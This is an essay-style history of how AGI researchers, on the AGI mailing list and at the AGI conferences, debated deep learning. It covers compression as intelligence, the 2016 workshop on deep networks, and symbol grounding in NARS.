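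In a late 2022 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, Goertzel placed himself between critics such as Marcus, who think deep networks are the wrong approach, and the many people who think they need only a few more tweaks. He thought deep networks could be a significant component of an AGI, but that they recorded shallow patterns instead of building a model of the world. His example was a language model's advice to cut up a large table with a table saw to get it through a small door. A table saw is a bench with a blade sticking up through it, and the model's training data certainly included carpentry manuals that explain this. Current models don't make that mistake. He also predicted, correctly, that chatbots would soon pass for human in a casual ten-minute chat, but thought that fooling an expert for two hours would take real general intelligence.

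By September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was saying that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society, which organises the AGI conferences, observed that neither had given a definition or a test, and set out to assess GPT-6 Astra against the tests researchers had proposed.

Goertzel made his best reply to results like Astra's in the 2022 interview, before those results existed. He granted that perhaps no single human task requires general intelligence. With enough work on the training data and enough computing time, narrow methods might master any given task, including making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. General intelligence would still be a real and separate ability, because it concerns what a system does when faced with something that nobody has done a million times before. On this view, progress on his four tasks of 2014 shows only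 that they were poor tests of general intelligence.

The distinction is sound, and engineers run into it whenever a self-driving car meets a left turn unlike any in its training data. But Goertzel still has to say which unfamiliar situations would count, or any success can be called narrow after the fact. His examples included a protein-folding program that could handle the molecules of an alien biology and an artist who breaks with earlier art as Matisse did. ARC-AGI-3 is a more practical attempt at the same thing. Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that it could handle the alien molecules, but in 2022 Goertzel saw no evidence that such architectures could produce a result of this kind.

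## Debate on the AGI mailing list

Goertzel's October 2015 post was a reply to members of the AGI list who were excited about DeepMind. Five searches of the list's public archives for messages from 2012 to 2016 about DeepMind, Atari or AlphaGo found none, but the archives are spread over several websites and searches reach only part of them. The threads that can be found show how a few people argued, but not what most members believed or when opinion shifted.

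The nearest substitute for the mailing list debate is the readers' comments under *Is Google Deep Mind Close to Achieving AGI?* One anonymous reader thought DeepMind was running out of easy toy problems and would soon hit a series of walls, including symbol grounding and the choice of subgoals. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui earlier that month counted against this view, but DeepMind had not yet announced it. Another reader was more impressed by Geoffrey Hinton, who had spoken at the same event about "thought vectors", lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of words and sentences. This reader expected them to be the key, which was a good guess, since today's language models turn all their text into such lists.

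### The planner thread of December 2013

The most useful surviving exchange about deep learning began on 27 December 2013, when a member got stuck writing a planner, a program that looks for a series of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Somebody has to describe the initial state before the planner can start. A robot asked to make tea receives millions of pixel values, but its plan depends on a few facts, such as where the kettle is. The member wanted to know how a program could pick out those facts for itself.

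A second member's advice was to build perception first and planning on top of it, since babies observe and correlate long before they plan anything. (The planner's author disagreed: babies do plan, and one of their basic plans is to cry, which serves them in many situations and perhaps as a last resort.) For perception this member recommended an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a narrow middle layer. The example had five input values, three middle units and five outputs. Training reduces the difference between the input $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

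$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

For example, the five values might be a box's width, height and depth, the sum of all three, and the width minus the height. The last two follow from the others, so three numbers are enough to rebuild all five, and the network can find such a code without anyone specifying the relationship. If three numbers are too few, some error remains, but the middle layer still keeps whatever helps most with the reconstruction. The builder then discards the output half and passes the three numbers on. A second autoencoder can compress them further, and a stack of several should give increasingly general descriptions. The planner would treat these descriptions as points on a map and actions as the roads between them, so it could use the same map to find a route to a new goal.

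A third member doubted that autoencoders could find the right features. The member argued that this had always been the hard part of AI, and that if autoencoders could do it, someone should be able to prove it right now. The member also thought the word "unsupervised" gave the algorithms too much credit, and asked whether their advocate had ever written an autoencoder, which the advocate had not.

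Part of the proof already existed in a network that Google had described in June 2012. The network, a stack of autoencoders with more than a billion connections, was trained on unlabelled still frames from YouTube, and one of its units learned to detect cats. After further training on labelled pictures, it sorted images into 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% improvement on the previous best.

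The sceptic had a stronger argument about relevance. An autoencoder keeps information that reduces the reconstruction error, which may not be the information the planner needs. In Pong, the ball covers only a handful of pixels, so a network can leave it out with almost no increase in error, even though the game depends on it. The list had discussed this problem in December 2008, when Demski, later a researcher at MIRI, warned that lossy compression may discard a feature that somebody wants later. Demski advised using supervised learning whenever one knows what one wants to compute.

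DeepMind had posted its first Atari paper eight days before the thread began, but none of the surviving messages mention it. The paper's program, DQN, had no separate stage for finding features. The error in its reward estimates trained the whole network, which pushed it to represent things that affected reward, such as the ball. The autoencoder's advocate had suggested something close to this, that the planner should report back which features proved useful. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) works similarly, learning an internal description of a game only from how well it supports planning. Reconstruction has also worked well in Dreamer, a program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learns to reconstruct what it sees and practises inside the resulting model of the world.

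The advocate, though the most enthusiastic person in the thread, called the whole subject "the current deep learning fad". The advocate attributed the fad partly to *pretraining*, which involves training an autoencoder on the data, replacing its output layer with a new one, and then training the modified network on the task itself. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, dates the revival of neural networks to 2006, when Hinton, Yee-Whye Teh and others found a fast way to train deep networks one layer at a time.

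By the end of 2013 this method was already falling out of use in image recognition. In 2012 AlexNet had started from random weights and learned from labelled pictures alone. This was possible because it had over a million labels, fast graphics processors and simpler units that let the training signal pass through many layers. So people in the thread credited the boom to a method that AlexNet, its most famous result, had not used. The broader idea of learning first from unlabelled data came back a few years later in GPT, where the "P" stands for "pre-trained". A GPT model learns from unlabelled text before anyone adapts it to a particular use, but all its layers are trained together, and it predicts the next piece of text instead of squeezing its input through a bottleneck.

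### Prediction as compression

The autoencoder's advocate remarked that members had already discussed "the deep relationship of intelligence to compression". Compression was the favourite subject of a small group on the list, led by James Bowery and Matt Mahoney, who writes data compression programs. They held that predicting text and compressing it are the same task, and that doing it extremely well requires knowing a good deal about the world.

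The first half of this is a theorem. If a predictor gives probability $p$ to the symbol that actually comes next, then storing that symbol costs

$$\text{cost in bits} = -\log_2 p$$

At $p = 0.5$ the loss is 1 bit, and at $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.15 bits. If the predictor gives 0.9 to one of two symbols and the other turns up, the loss is 3.3 bits, because that symbol had a probability of 0.1. A predictor that says 0.9 and is right nine times in ten therefore has an average loss of 0.47 bits, less than half the loss from giving each symbol 0.5.

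*Arithmetic coding* gets very close to these code lengths in practice. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next symbol a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that occurs, divides it the same way for the following symbol, and so on. At the end it stores one number from the final slice. Likely text leaves a wide slice, so the number needs few digits. The decompressor runs the same predictor, draws the same slices and uses the stored number to recover the symbols.

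The claim about knowledge has been argued for but not proved. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, points out that "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly alike, and that a good model of English gives the first a far higher probability. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's FAQ, uses a Wikipedia passage with words missing. One missing word is the number of types of character reference, which the passage then lists. To fill in "two" with confidence, a program has to count the items in the list.

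Mahoney took the argument as far as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. If a program knew the probability of every string of text, it could work out how likely each answer $a$ is after a question $q$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

It could then choose answers as often as people do, and a judge could not tell the difference. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney's 1999 abstract, concludes that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. Mahoney answered the objection that people are bad at compressing text by arguing that they are good at the difficult part, judging which sentences are likely, and bad only at assigning the codes, which any computer can do.

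Bowery proposed a compression contest in 2005 and suggested Wikipedia as the text. Marcus Hutter paid for it, and it began in 2006 as the Hutter Prize. Entrants compress an extract from the English Wikipedia, at first 100 million bytes. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text in the program and submit an empty file. In *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, Bowery (2020) announced a larger prize of €500,000 for compressing a billion bytes, and called the contest an advance on the Turing test because it rewards gradual progress.

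The records show a weakness in the idea. According to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the contest's home page, the latest winners, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, compressed the billion bytes to about 111 million in September 2024, or 0.89 bits per character. Claude Shannon's experiments with people guessing letters had put English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, so the program is within the human range, yet it cannot hold a conversation. The comparison is loose, because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup, and Mahoney admitted that nobody had measured people on it. A bigger difficulty is that understanding saves few bits. Counting the list to get "two" might save three or four, while better handling of markup saves a little on almost every line. One winning entry improved compression by rearranging the articles to put similar ones together.

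Members also used compression to test other people's theories. In October 2024 Bowery asked how a network based on adaptive resonance theory, a neural network theory from the 1970s, shortens the description of its own connections when it memorizes a body of text. Grossberg, who devised the theory, replied with theorems about stable learning but gave no figure for the length of the description. Mahoney did not accept every theory built on compression. In an undated message, Jan quotes his objection that AIXI cannot be computed and that good approximations are intractable beyond toy problems. The same message describes one toy example, a program that used a data compressor to learn Pac-Man from reward.

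### What language models share with the contest

Developers train language models to give high probability to the next *token*, a word or part of a word, by minimizing the average of $-\log_2 p$, up to a choice of units, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the same quantity the compression school minimizes. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues call it a "maximum-compression objective". They connected Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to an arithmetic coder and used it to compress a billion bytes each of text, images and speech. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column includes the size of the model.

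| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech | Text, with model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat programs designed for pictures and sound, although its training data was mainly text and it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. The paper's abstract reports even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. This is good evidence that a text predictor learns to pick up patterns in general. The small network learned only Wikipedia's patterns and made images and speech larger.

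Under the Hutter Prize's rules, however, Chinchilla does very badly, because the model takes up 140 times as much space as the text. The compression school and the language model builders diverged on this point. The prize counts every byte and limits entrants to one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger, saving a hundredth of a bit per byte, would need about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. The contest's organisers point out that entrants can avoid counting a network's weights by submitting it untrained and having it learn as it reads, but they say such networks are too slow for the limits. Mahoney had also argued in 2009 against using more than a gigabyte of text, because a program with a larger collection could count phrases instead of learning grammar and meaning. Language models were instead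 trained on trillions of words, and still learned grammar and meaning.

Mahoney was right on a more basic point. He expected programs that learned from raw text to do better than hand-coded knowledge, which he wrote had failed for 50 years, but he called it an open question whether learning from text would be enough. The Hutter Prize's organisers even thought that text could supply the meaning of words without any pictures, since a large enough collection relates "house" to "tree", "right of" and everything else. Harnad's dictionary argument implies that this should fail. Language models now answer questions about scenes from written descriptions alone, so the compression school has the stronger case on anything testable in writing.

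Compression also tracks ability fairly well across models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared bits per character with scores on standard tests and found correlations of −0.95 for trivia questions and about −0.89 for both common sense and a broad academic exam. The correlations are negative because fewer bits mean better compression. Larger models trained on more data improve on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that compression causes the ability. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects to treating program code like other text, given its strict syntax. After training a chatbot to predict text, developers also reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check, which moves the model away from Mahoney's ideal of answering exactly as people do.

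### Influence or resemblance

Some influence on deep learning research is documented. In 2013 Alex Graves, who soon afterwards co-authored the Atari paper, trained a recurrent network to predict the Hutter Prize's Wikipedia file and credited Hutter, Bowery and Mahoney with organising the contest. OpenAI tested GPT-2 on the same file in 2019. Delétang and colleagues also used it, and cited an early paper by Mahoney on compressing text with neural networks. Hutter was a co-author, as was Joel Veness, who had worked on the *Nature* version of DQN.

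No such record connects the AGI list to the decision to train large models on next-word prediction. That method has older and better-documented origins. Shannon was estimating the predictability of English by 1950, and speech recognition researchers had long judged their models by *perplexity*, which is the next-word prediction loss in another form. Mahoney cited both. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that after 20 years the contest has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI", beyond supplying convenient test files.

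Mahoney told the list in November 2023 that the work was getting results, because the best compressors now used neural networks like those in language models. The top compressor on his own benchmark used a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT. But Google researchers had invented the transformer in 2017 for translation, and the compression programmers borrowed it.

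## The AGI conferences and the 2016 workshop on deep networks

The AGI conference left a much fuller record than the mailing list because it published its papers every year. Very few of them were about deep learning. The table below counts papers with "neural network(s)" or "deep learning" in the title. The titles for 2012 to 2015 come from the computer science bibliography dblp (*AGI 2012*, *AGI 2013*, *AGI 2014* and *AGI 2015*), and those for 2016 come from the proceedings edited by Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016).

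| Conference | Papers | Matching titles | Subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2012, Oxford | 38 | 1 | Networks that combine concept formation with reasoning |
| 2013, Beijing | 23 | 1 | Deep learning perception joined to probabilistic logic |
| 2014, Quebec City | 30 | 1 | Analysis of how a network processes information |
| 2015, Berlin | 41 | 1 | Goertzel's "pathologies" paper |
| 2016, New York | 36 | 3 | A neural extension of the Sigma architecture; deep learning and compression; large networks of realistic neurons |

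That makes 7 papers out of 168. The phrase "deep learning" appears in only three titles, and Goertzel wrote or co-wrote two of those papers. Counting titles is crude because it misses Goertzel's 2012 paper on DeSTIN and a 2014 paper on word vectors in Sigma, and includes work on biologically realistic neurons that has little to do with deep learning. But a broader rule would add only a few papers a year.

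Deep learning already had large conferences of its own, so its researchers had little reason to send their results to a small AGI conference, though they could send it speculative work that had no other obvious venue. The low numbers weren't due to ignorance, since the 2016 programme committee included Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rupesh Srivastava and Klaus Greff, who in 2015 had introduced highway networks, a design that made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. Schmidhuber's only paper at the 2016 conference was about systems that improve themselves.

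The organisers were more interested in deep learning than the table suggests. They invited Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the best-known researchers in the field, to speak at the 2014 conference, the first after DeepMind's Atari paper. AGI Conference's *Keynotes* lists his talk as "Deep Learning for AI", and AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013), a page first posted the year before the conference, lists him as the opening keynote speaker on 2 August. The talks that afternoon covered causal learning, sceptical reasoning and what AGI researchers could learn from Wittgenstein. Two of them used neural networks, both of older types. Bengio came back in the early 2020s to speak on conscious processing and systematic generalization, topics much closer to the conference's usual concerns.

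### Smith and Harrigan at the 2016 workshop

The 2016 conference met in New York that July, four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Its keynote speakers, shared with three neighbouring meetings, were Stephen Grossberg, the psychologist Gary Marcus, John Laird of Soar and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. None of them represented the deep learning laboratories, but the organisers held a two-hour workshop on the question "Can Deep Neural Networks Solve the Problems of Artificial General Intelligence?" BICA 2016's *Program for Sunday, July 17th* (2016) lists it as starting half an hour after the end of Marcus's talk.

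Leslie Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, concluded from the other speakers' abstracts that they all opposed deep networks, so he decided to argue the other side. In *Deep neural networks*, Smith (2016) conceded that he did not think the networks then in use could solve the problems of AGI, though he thought they would make useful components. His defence was that the term "deep neural network" covers far more than those networks.

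Smith listed additions that would not change the meaning of the phrase. Feedback connections would let earlier inputs affect how a network handles the present one, which matters because the world changes over time. Sensors and some kind of body would give the network a domain to act in. Its units could be closer to real neurons, which send timed spikes and release chemicals such as nitric oxide that spread and alter many connections at once. Networks could be wide as well as deep. His example was the *reservoir network*, in which a few inputs feed a large, randomly connected pool of neurons and training adjusts only the final readout.

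A human brain is a deep neural network in this extended sense, and people reason logically, so Smith concluded that logic could be a structure within a network instead of an alternative to one. He called such networks "the only show in town" for a system that has to survive in unpredictable conditions, because he thought no other technique had any promise of robustness.

This argument depends on how it defines a deep neural network. If a brain counts as one, then some deep neural network can be generally intelligent, but an engineer still doesn't know which one to build. Smith's list of additions is more useful because readers can check it against what worked. Handling time was essential, although today's language models mostly do it by taking in a long stretch of text at once, not through the feedback connections he described. They also widen their internal representation in every layer,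 typically fourfold, before narrowing it again, which loosely resembles his wide networks. Spikes, diffusing chemicals and realistic neurons have not been necessary so far, and neither has a body, at least for anything a person can do in writing.

Smith also offered a different explanation for the fooling images in Goertzel's "pathologies" paper. He blamed a lack of preprocessing, since signals reach the brain's cortex only after the eye and other structures have processed them. Later results are mixed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several defences that altered a picture before the network received it. Two years later Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a simulation of the first visual area of the cortex in front of ordinary image networks and made them noticeably harder to fool. That supports part of Smith's guess, although the improved networks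 could still be fooled.

Cosmo Harrigan, who had helped teach an OpenCog tutorial at the 2014 conference, spoke after Smith. In *Deep learning for AGI*, Harrigan (2016) surveyed two years of research, much of it from DeepMind, to show that the field was already moving beyond recognising patterns.

One example was the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write. To read, the network produces a key $k$ and compares it with every memory slot $m_i$. The result $r$ is an average of the slots, weighted by how well each one matches:

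$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{sim}(k,\,m_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{sim}(k,\,m_j)}}, \qquad r = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favor the best match. With $\beta$ at 3 and only two slots, with similarities of 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. Because the network reads a weighted average of the slots, every small change to the key has some effect on the result. If it fetched only the best match, as an ordinary computer would, a tiny change to the key would usually change nothing, and training would have no way to determine how to improve the key. With the weighted average, the network could learn through training what to store and when to look it up, and it learned simple tasks such as sorting.

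Harrigan also covered networks that learn programs. The neural programmer-interpreter reached perfect accuracy after eight training examples, far fewer than an ordinary sequence network needed. The result is less surprising given that each example included every step of the program's execution. Harrigan then described *episodic control*, a method for learning quickly from reward that stores action sequences that led to reward and repeats them.

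His other main theme was *intrinsic motivation*, which gives an agent extra reward for things like discovery, to help it when the real reward is rare. One version, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. In a predictable world it equals $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of different situations the agent can bring about. A dead end where every action has the same result scores 0 bits, and a junction with four distinct outcomes scores 2 bits.

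Harrigan pointed to progress on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DQN had scored zero. In one program, a network chose an intermediate goal, such as reaching the key, and a second network earned reward for reaching it. The program did much better than DQN, but its designers had built a detector to pick out the objects that could serve as goals. Two years later, OpenAI trained an agent without such a detector. It earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it beat the average human score.

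Harrigan expected more hybrid systems, with cognitive architectures built from deep learning components. He also expected future networks to have more built-in structure and to look very different from those of 2016. The forecast about hybrids has held up well, as language models now work with search engines, program interpreters and files of notes. But the networks themselves now have less built-in structure. A language model is a stack of nearly identical layers, and its most important operation is closely related to the neural Turing machine's lookup, applied to the text so far. Researchers have mostly dropped the neural Turing machine's separate memory.

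### Wang and Li on learning

The sharpest theoretical objection to deep learning at the 2016 conference was in the main programme, not the workshop. Wang and Li argued in *Different Conceptions of Learning* that the field had settled on too narrow an idea of learning, which they called "algorithmic learning". In this kind of learning, one algorithm produces a model from training data, and the model then serves as a second algorithm that does the job. The model approximates a function from inputs to outputs, on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs.

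Pei Wang and Xiang Li thought an AGI would have to learn while it worked, with whatever time and knowledge it had, and that its answer to a question could change as its experience grew. Their alternative was "inferential learning", used in Wang's reasoning system NARS, in which each step of reasoning can also change the system's beliefs.

Their paper in the proceedings illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. From the observation that Tweety flies, NARS can conclude that canaries fly, that birds fly and that animals fly, and it keeps all three as tentative beliefs. Later experience includes many animals that can't fly, which weakens the claim about animals. The claim about canaries still holds, but it rests on fewer cases than the claim about birds, so the system comes to rely mostly on the claim about birds. It doesn't have to choose the right level of generality in advance.

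Wang and Li wrote that this approach naturally allows a system to learn from one example, in real time and throughout its life. They admitted that it makes the system less predictable, but said that NARS would not make the kind of incomprehensible mistakes that image networks make. The paper compares the two approaches by argument and includes no experiment in which NARS and a deep network learn the same task. No one had yet shown that NARS could learn anything as difficult as Go.

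Their description was fair to the image networks of 2016, but it underestimated what function approximation can do. Wang and Li had in mind a function such as

$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Once training is over, the same $x$ always leads to the same $y$. A language model also has fixed weights after training, but its input includes everything earlier in the conversation. A user can supply $k$ worked examples and then a new question $x$:

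$$y = f_\theta(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Changing the examples changes how the model answers $x$, even though its weights stay the same. If the examples pair English words with words of an invented language, the model can translate new sentences into that language. OpenAI showed this on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020. A fixed function can therefore behave like a learner if its input includes its history.

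This only partly answers Wang and Li, who wanted every experience to have a lasting effect on the system. What a model learns this way normally disappears when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it.

### Rohrer's four gaps

Brandon Rohrer, then at Microsoft and one of the conference's organisers, wanted his workshop talk, *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, to be inflammatory. He readily admitted that deep learning was good at finding patterns in raw pixels and sound, and asked what people could do that deep networks could not. He considered only behaviour that an outside observer could see, which was sensible because it made his claims testable without first settling what counts as a concept or a symbol. The four gaps he named were context switching, planning, generalization and adaptation.

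On context switching, Rohrer objected that existing systems mapped each set of inputs to one action, whereas people can respond to the same scene differently in different circumstances. He guessed that a self-driving car trained in the United States would need more than a five-minute lesson before it could drive in Britain.

A plain network has closed this gap for written work. The context is part of the input, so the same language model can translate a paragraph and then correct a program without retraining. DeepMind's Gato (2022) extended the method to other kinds of task. It used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption photographs and stack blocks with a robot arm, although specialised systems often did better.

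Self-driving cars have only partly achieved this. Wayve, a London company that trains a single network to drive, reported in 2025 that its British-trained system needed about 500 hours of American driving data to drive as well there as it did in Britain. That is far less than training a new system would take, but about 6,000 times as long as Rohrer's five-minute lesson.

DQN chose each action from what was on the screen, and Rohrer called its results awful in games that required planning a series of actions. He noted that Go and chess programs did plan, but with tree search. This was true of AlphaGo, whose designers had written the search procedure themselves.

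Adding search continued to work well in AlphaZero and MuZero, but networks have since taken over more of what search did. In 2024 DeepMind trained a network to rate chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the network learned to imitate the results of planning by Stockfish, a chess program that searches very deeply.

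Reasoning models are a better answer to Rohrer. These language models write out intermediate steps and backtrack when an approach fails. Developers train them by rewarding correct final answers, without having to specify the tree of options. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language. DeepMind's model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, which is a loose form of search, but most of the planning took place in the text the network generated as it worked. A network can therefore plan if it runs for long enough, whereas DQN made only a single pass per action.

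Rohrer criticised how convolutional networks generalise. They can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because they apply the same filters everywhere, but this doesn't help with things that look different but are similar in some other way. It also requires neighbouring inputs to be related, and a robot's cameras, microphones and range sensors don't fit into one grid.

Larger and more varied training data narrowed the first part of this gap. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as a standard network trained on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same kinds of object it scored 60% and the standard network 25%. CLIP could connect a drawing of a dog with a photograph of one, though very few of their pixels match. Its ability to generalize still depended a good deal on the variety of its training data. It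 got only 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a very simple classifier working directly from the pixels, apparently because its training data contained few pictures like them.

Engineers now have a simpler solution to the problem of the neat grid. They cut images, sound, text and robot movements into pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers and feed the whole sequence to one network, which learns which pieces are related. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used this approach for a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Under 3% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots and from pictures and text on the web, so what the network learned from those sources carried over to a different robot body and unfamiliar rooms.

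This success came mostly from plain networks with much more data. It largely supports Smith's side of the workshop, since the networks became more general without a separate reasoning system.

Rohrer proposed a good test of adaptation, in which a computer and a person each play ten games of chess and then play each other. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to master chess, so it would have played very badly after ten. Rohrer also wanted benchmarks in which a system learns one set of tasks and then faces a completely new one, or in which the world changes partway through.

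Deep reinforcement learning now needs far less play than it did then. DQN needed about 38 days' worth of play for each Atari game. In 2021 EfficientZero, which combined a learned model of the game with tree search, beat the human benchmark on average across 26 games after two hours of play in each. By 2023 a larger network with a better training method had reached human level in the same two hours without search.

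Rohrer's chess test would give a language model an unfair advantage, since it has already read a great deal about chess. Newly invented games avoid this problem. The best current equivalent is ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, and scored well over half without this. The network supplied most of the ability to adapt, and the software around it supplied the rest.

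Rohrer asked about behaviour, and by that measure the gap is nearly closed for small, self-contained worlds. Wang and Li would still object that Astra's weights did not change while it played. Fixed weights matter more in a job that lasts months than in a game, because in the longer job the system has to store what it learns as notes and find the right ones later.

### Recent conferences and language models

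Language models have not become the main focus of the AGI conference. AGI Conference lists twelve keynote speakers for 2025, including the biologist Michael Levin, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and several builders of cognitive architectures. Only Tatiana Shavrina of Meta worked for a company known for building large language models. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) reported a July 2026 programme on neuroscience, symbolic AI and hybrid approaches, with Google DeepMind among the institutions represented. AGI Society's *Events* lists Marcus, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik among the speakers.

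These lists reflect the organisers' choices more than the views of everyone who attends, but several speakers have explained elsewhere what they think language models lack. Sutton argued in a 2025 interview that these models learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. This is a strong objection to training on text alone, but it applies less well to reasoning models, which also learn from whether their attempts succeed. Gopnik and three co-authors argued in *Science* the same year that large models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, through which people use what others have learned. The comparison explains why these models contain so much knowledge, but not how one of them can work out the rules of a game that nobody has written about.

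*AGI-26*, an events site's listing for the 2026 conference, describes the participants as working to get from "today's narrow AI" to general machine intelligence. A language model that writes software and plays unfamiliar games may lack other abilities, but it is hardly narrow in the original sense of the word.

Michael Timothy Bennett, another 2025 keynote speaker, was more moderate in an overview of the field that year. He accepted that very large trained networks now dominated AI and compared them with systems such as NARS and Goertzel's Hyperon. He still expected AGI to combine several methods, much as Harrigan had in 2016. He thought the main obstacles were now the amounts of data and energy the networks need.

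## Symbol grounding in NARS, Numenta and Vicarious

AGI builders distrusted deep learning largely because they doubted that a network's dog detector amounted to a concept of a dog. The standard statement of this doubt was Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper on symbol grounding. Pei Wang answered Harnad directly. Jeff Hawkins of Numenta and his former colleague Dileep George, who co-founded Vicarious, approached the subject by studying the brain and expected understanding to begin with perception.

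### Harnad's argument

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, criticized *symbol systems*, which manipulate tokens according to explicit rules. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, but people can interpret the tokens as statements about the world. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although it behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it doesn't contain that rule in explicit form.

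Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language from his Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way. Those scholars relied on a language they already had and on their knowledge of the world, neither of which a program with only symbols has.

Harnad thought that people who gave the obvious reply, to attach a camera, badly underestimated the symbol grounding problem, because most of the problem is getting a program to pick out the horses in the camera image.

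In his own proposal, the system first forms *iconic representations*, copies of the pattern that an object casts on the eye. These are enough to judge how alike two animals look, but not to decide which animals are horses, because the images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. To identify horses, the system needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from things that resemble them. Once it has categorical representations for both "horse" and "stripes", it can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", and could then recognise a zebra at first sight.

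Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the detectors. In 1990 they could handle only toy problems, but by 2012 AlexNet could do this job, so deep learning supplied the part that Harnad had left open. He wanted a hybrid because he thought a network could name things but could not combine the names into statements.

### NARS and meaning from experience

Wang agreed that symbols need grounding but denied that grounding requires cameras. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) begins with the usual way of giving a formal language meaning, in which a person specifies what each word stands for. The specification tells the person what the words mean, but the reasoning program has no access to it. The program has only its experience, which for NARS is a stream of sentences in its own formal language, so Wang defined both truth and meaning by that experience.

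The basic sentence is $S \to P$, roughly "S is a kind of P". The meaning of "raven" consists of everything the system has learned to be a kind of raven and everything it has learned that a raven is a kind of. The truth of a sentence is a pair of numbers, calculated from the amount of positive evidence $w^+$ and the total evidence $w$:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

The *frequency* $f$ is the share of the evidence that is positive. The *confidence* $c$ is the amount of evidence so far divided by the sum of that amount and a fixed amount of future evidence, $k$, normally 1. Suppose NARS has ten pieces of evidence about whether ravens are black, and nine are positive. Then $f$ is 9/10 and $c$ is 10/11, or about 0.91. With 90 positive pieces out of 100, $f$ would be the same but $c$ would be about 0.99, and one more white raven would change the belief far less.

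NARS uses the same numbers when it generalises. If ravens are birds and ravens are black, it infers that birds are black, with a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 1/2, because ravens count as a single piece of evidence. White swans would give "birds are black" a frequency of 0, also with a confidence of 1/2. Merging the two results gives one positive piece of evidence out of two, so the frequency becomes 1/2, and the confidence rises to 2/3 because there is more evidence.

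Wang replied explicitly to the dictionary argument, saying that a dictionary reduces each word to other words, while NARS defines a term by relations that arose between the system and its environment. Those relations could not be rearranged at will, although a term such as "raven" could be respelled without changing anything. The arrow in $S \to P$ also has a fixed meaning, because the inference rules use it directly, so NARS can get some information even from a sentence made of two unfamiliar terms. Wang granted that its "bird" would be much poorer than a person's, but thought it "human chauvinistic" to call the term meaningless for that reason.

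Wang thought sensors could be added later. In *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, a two-page paper from 1998, he proposed that some nodes in the network of beliefs could stand for sensors or movements. He wrote it while working for Goertzel's company IntelliGenesis, which became Webmind. In *Embodiment*, he later argued that even a program on a laptop can have a body in the sense that matters, if it adapts to its experience and makes realistic assumptions about its environment.

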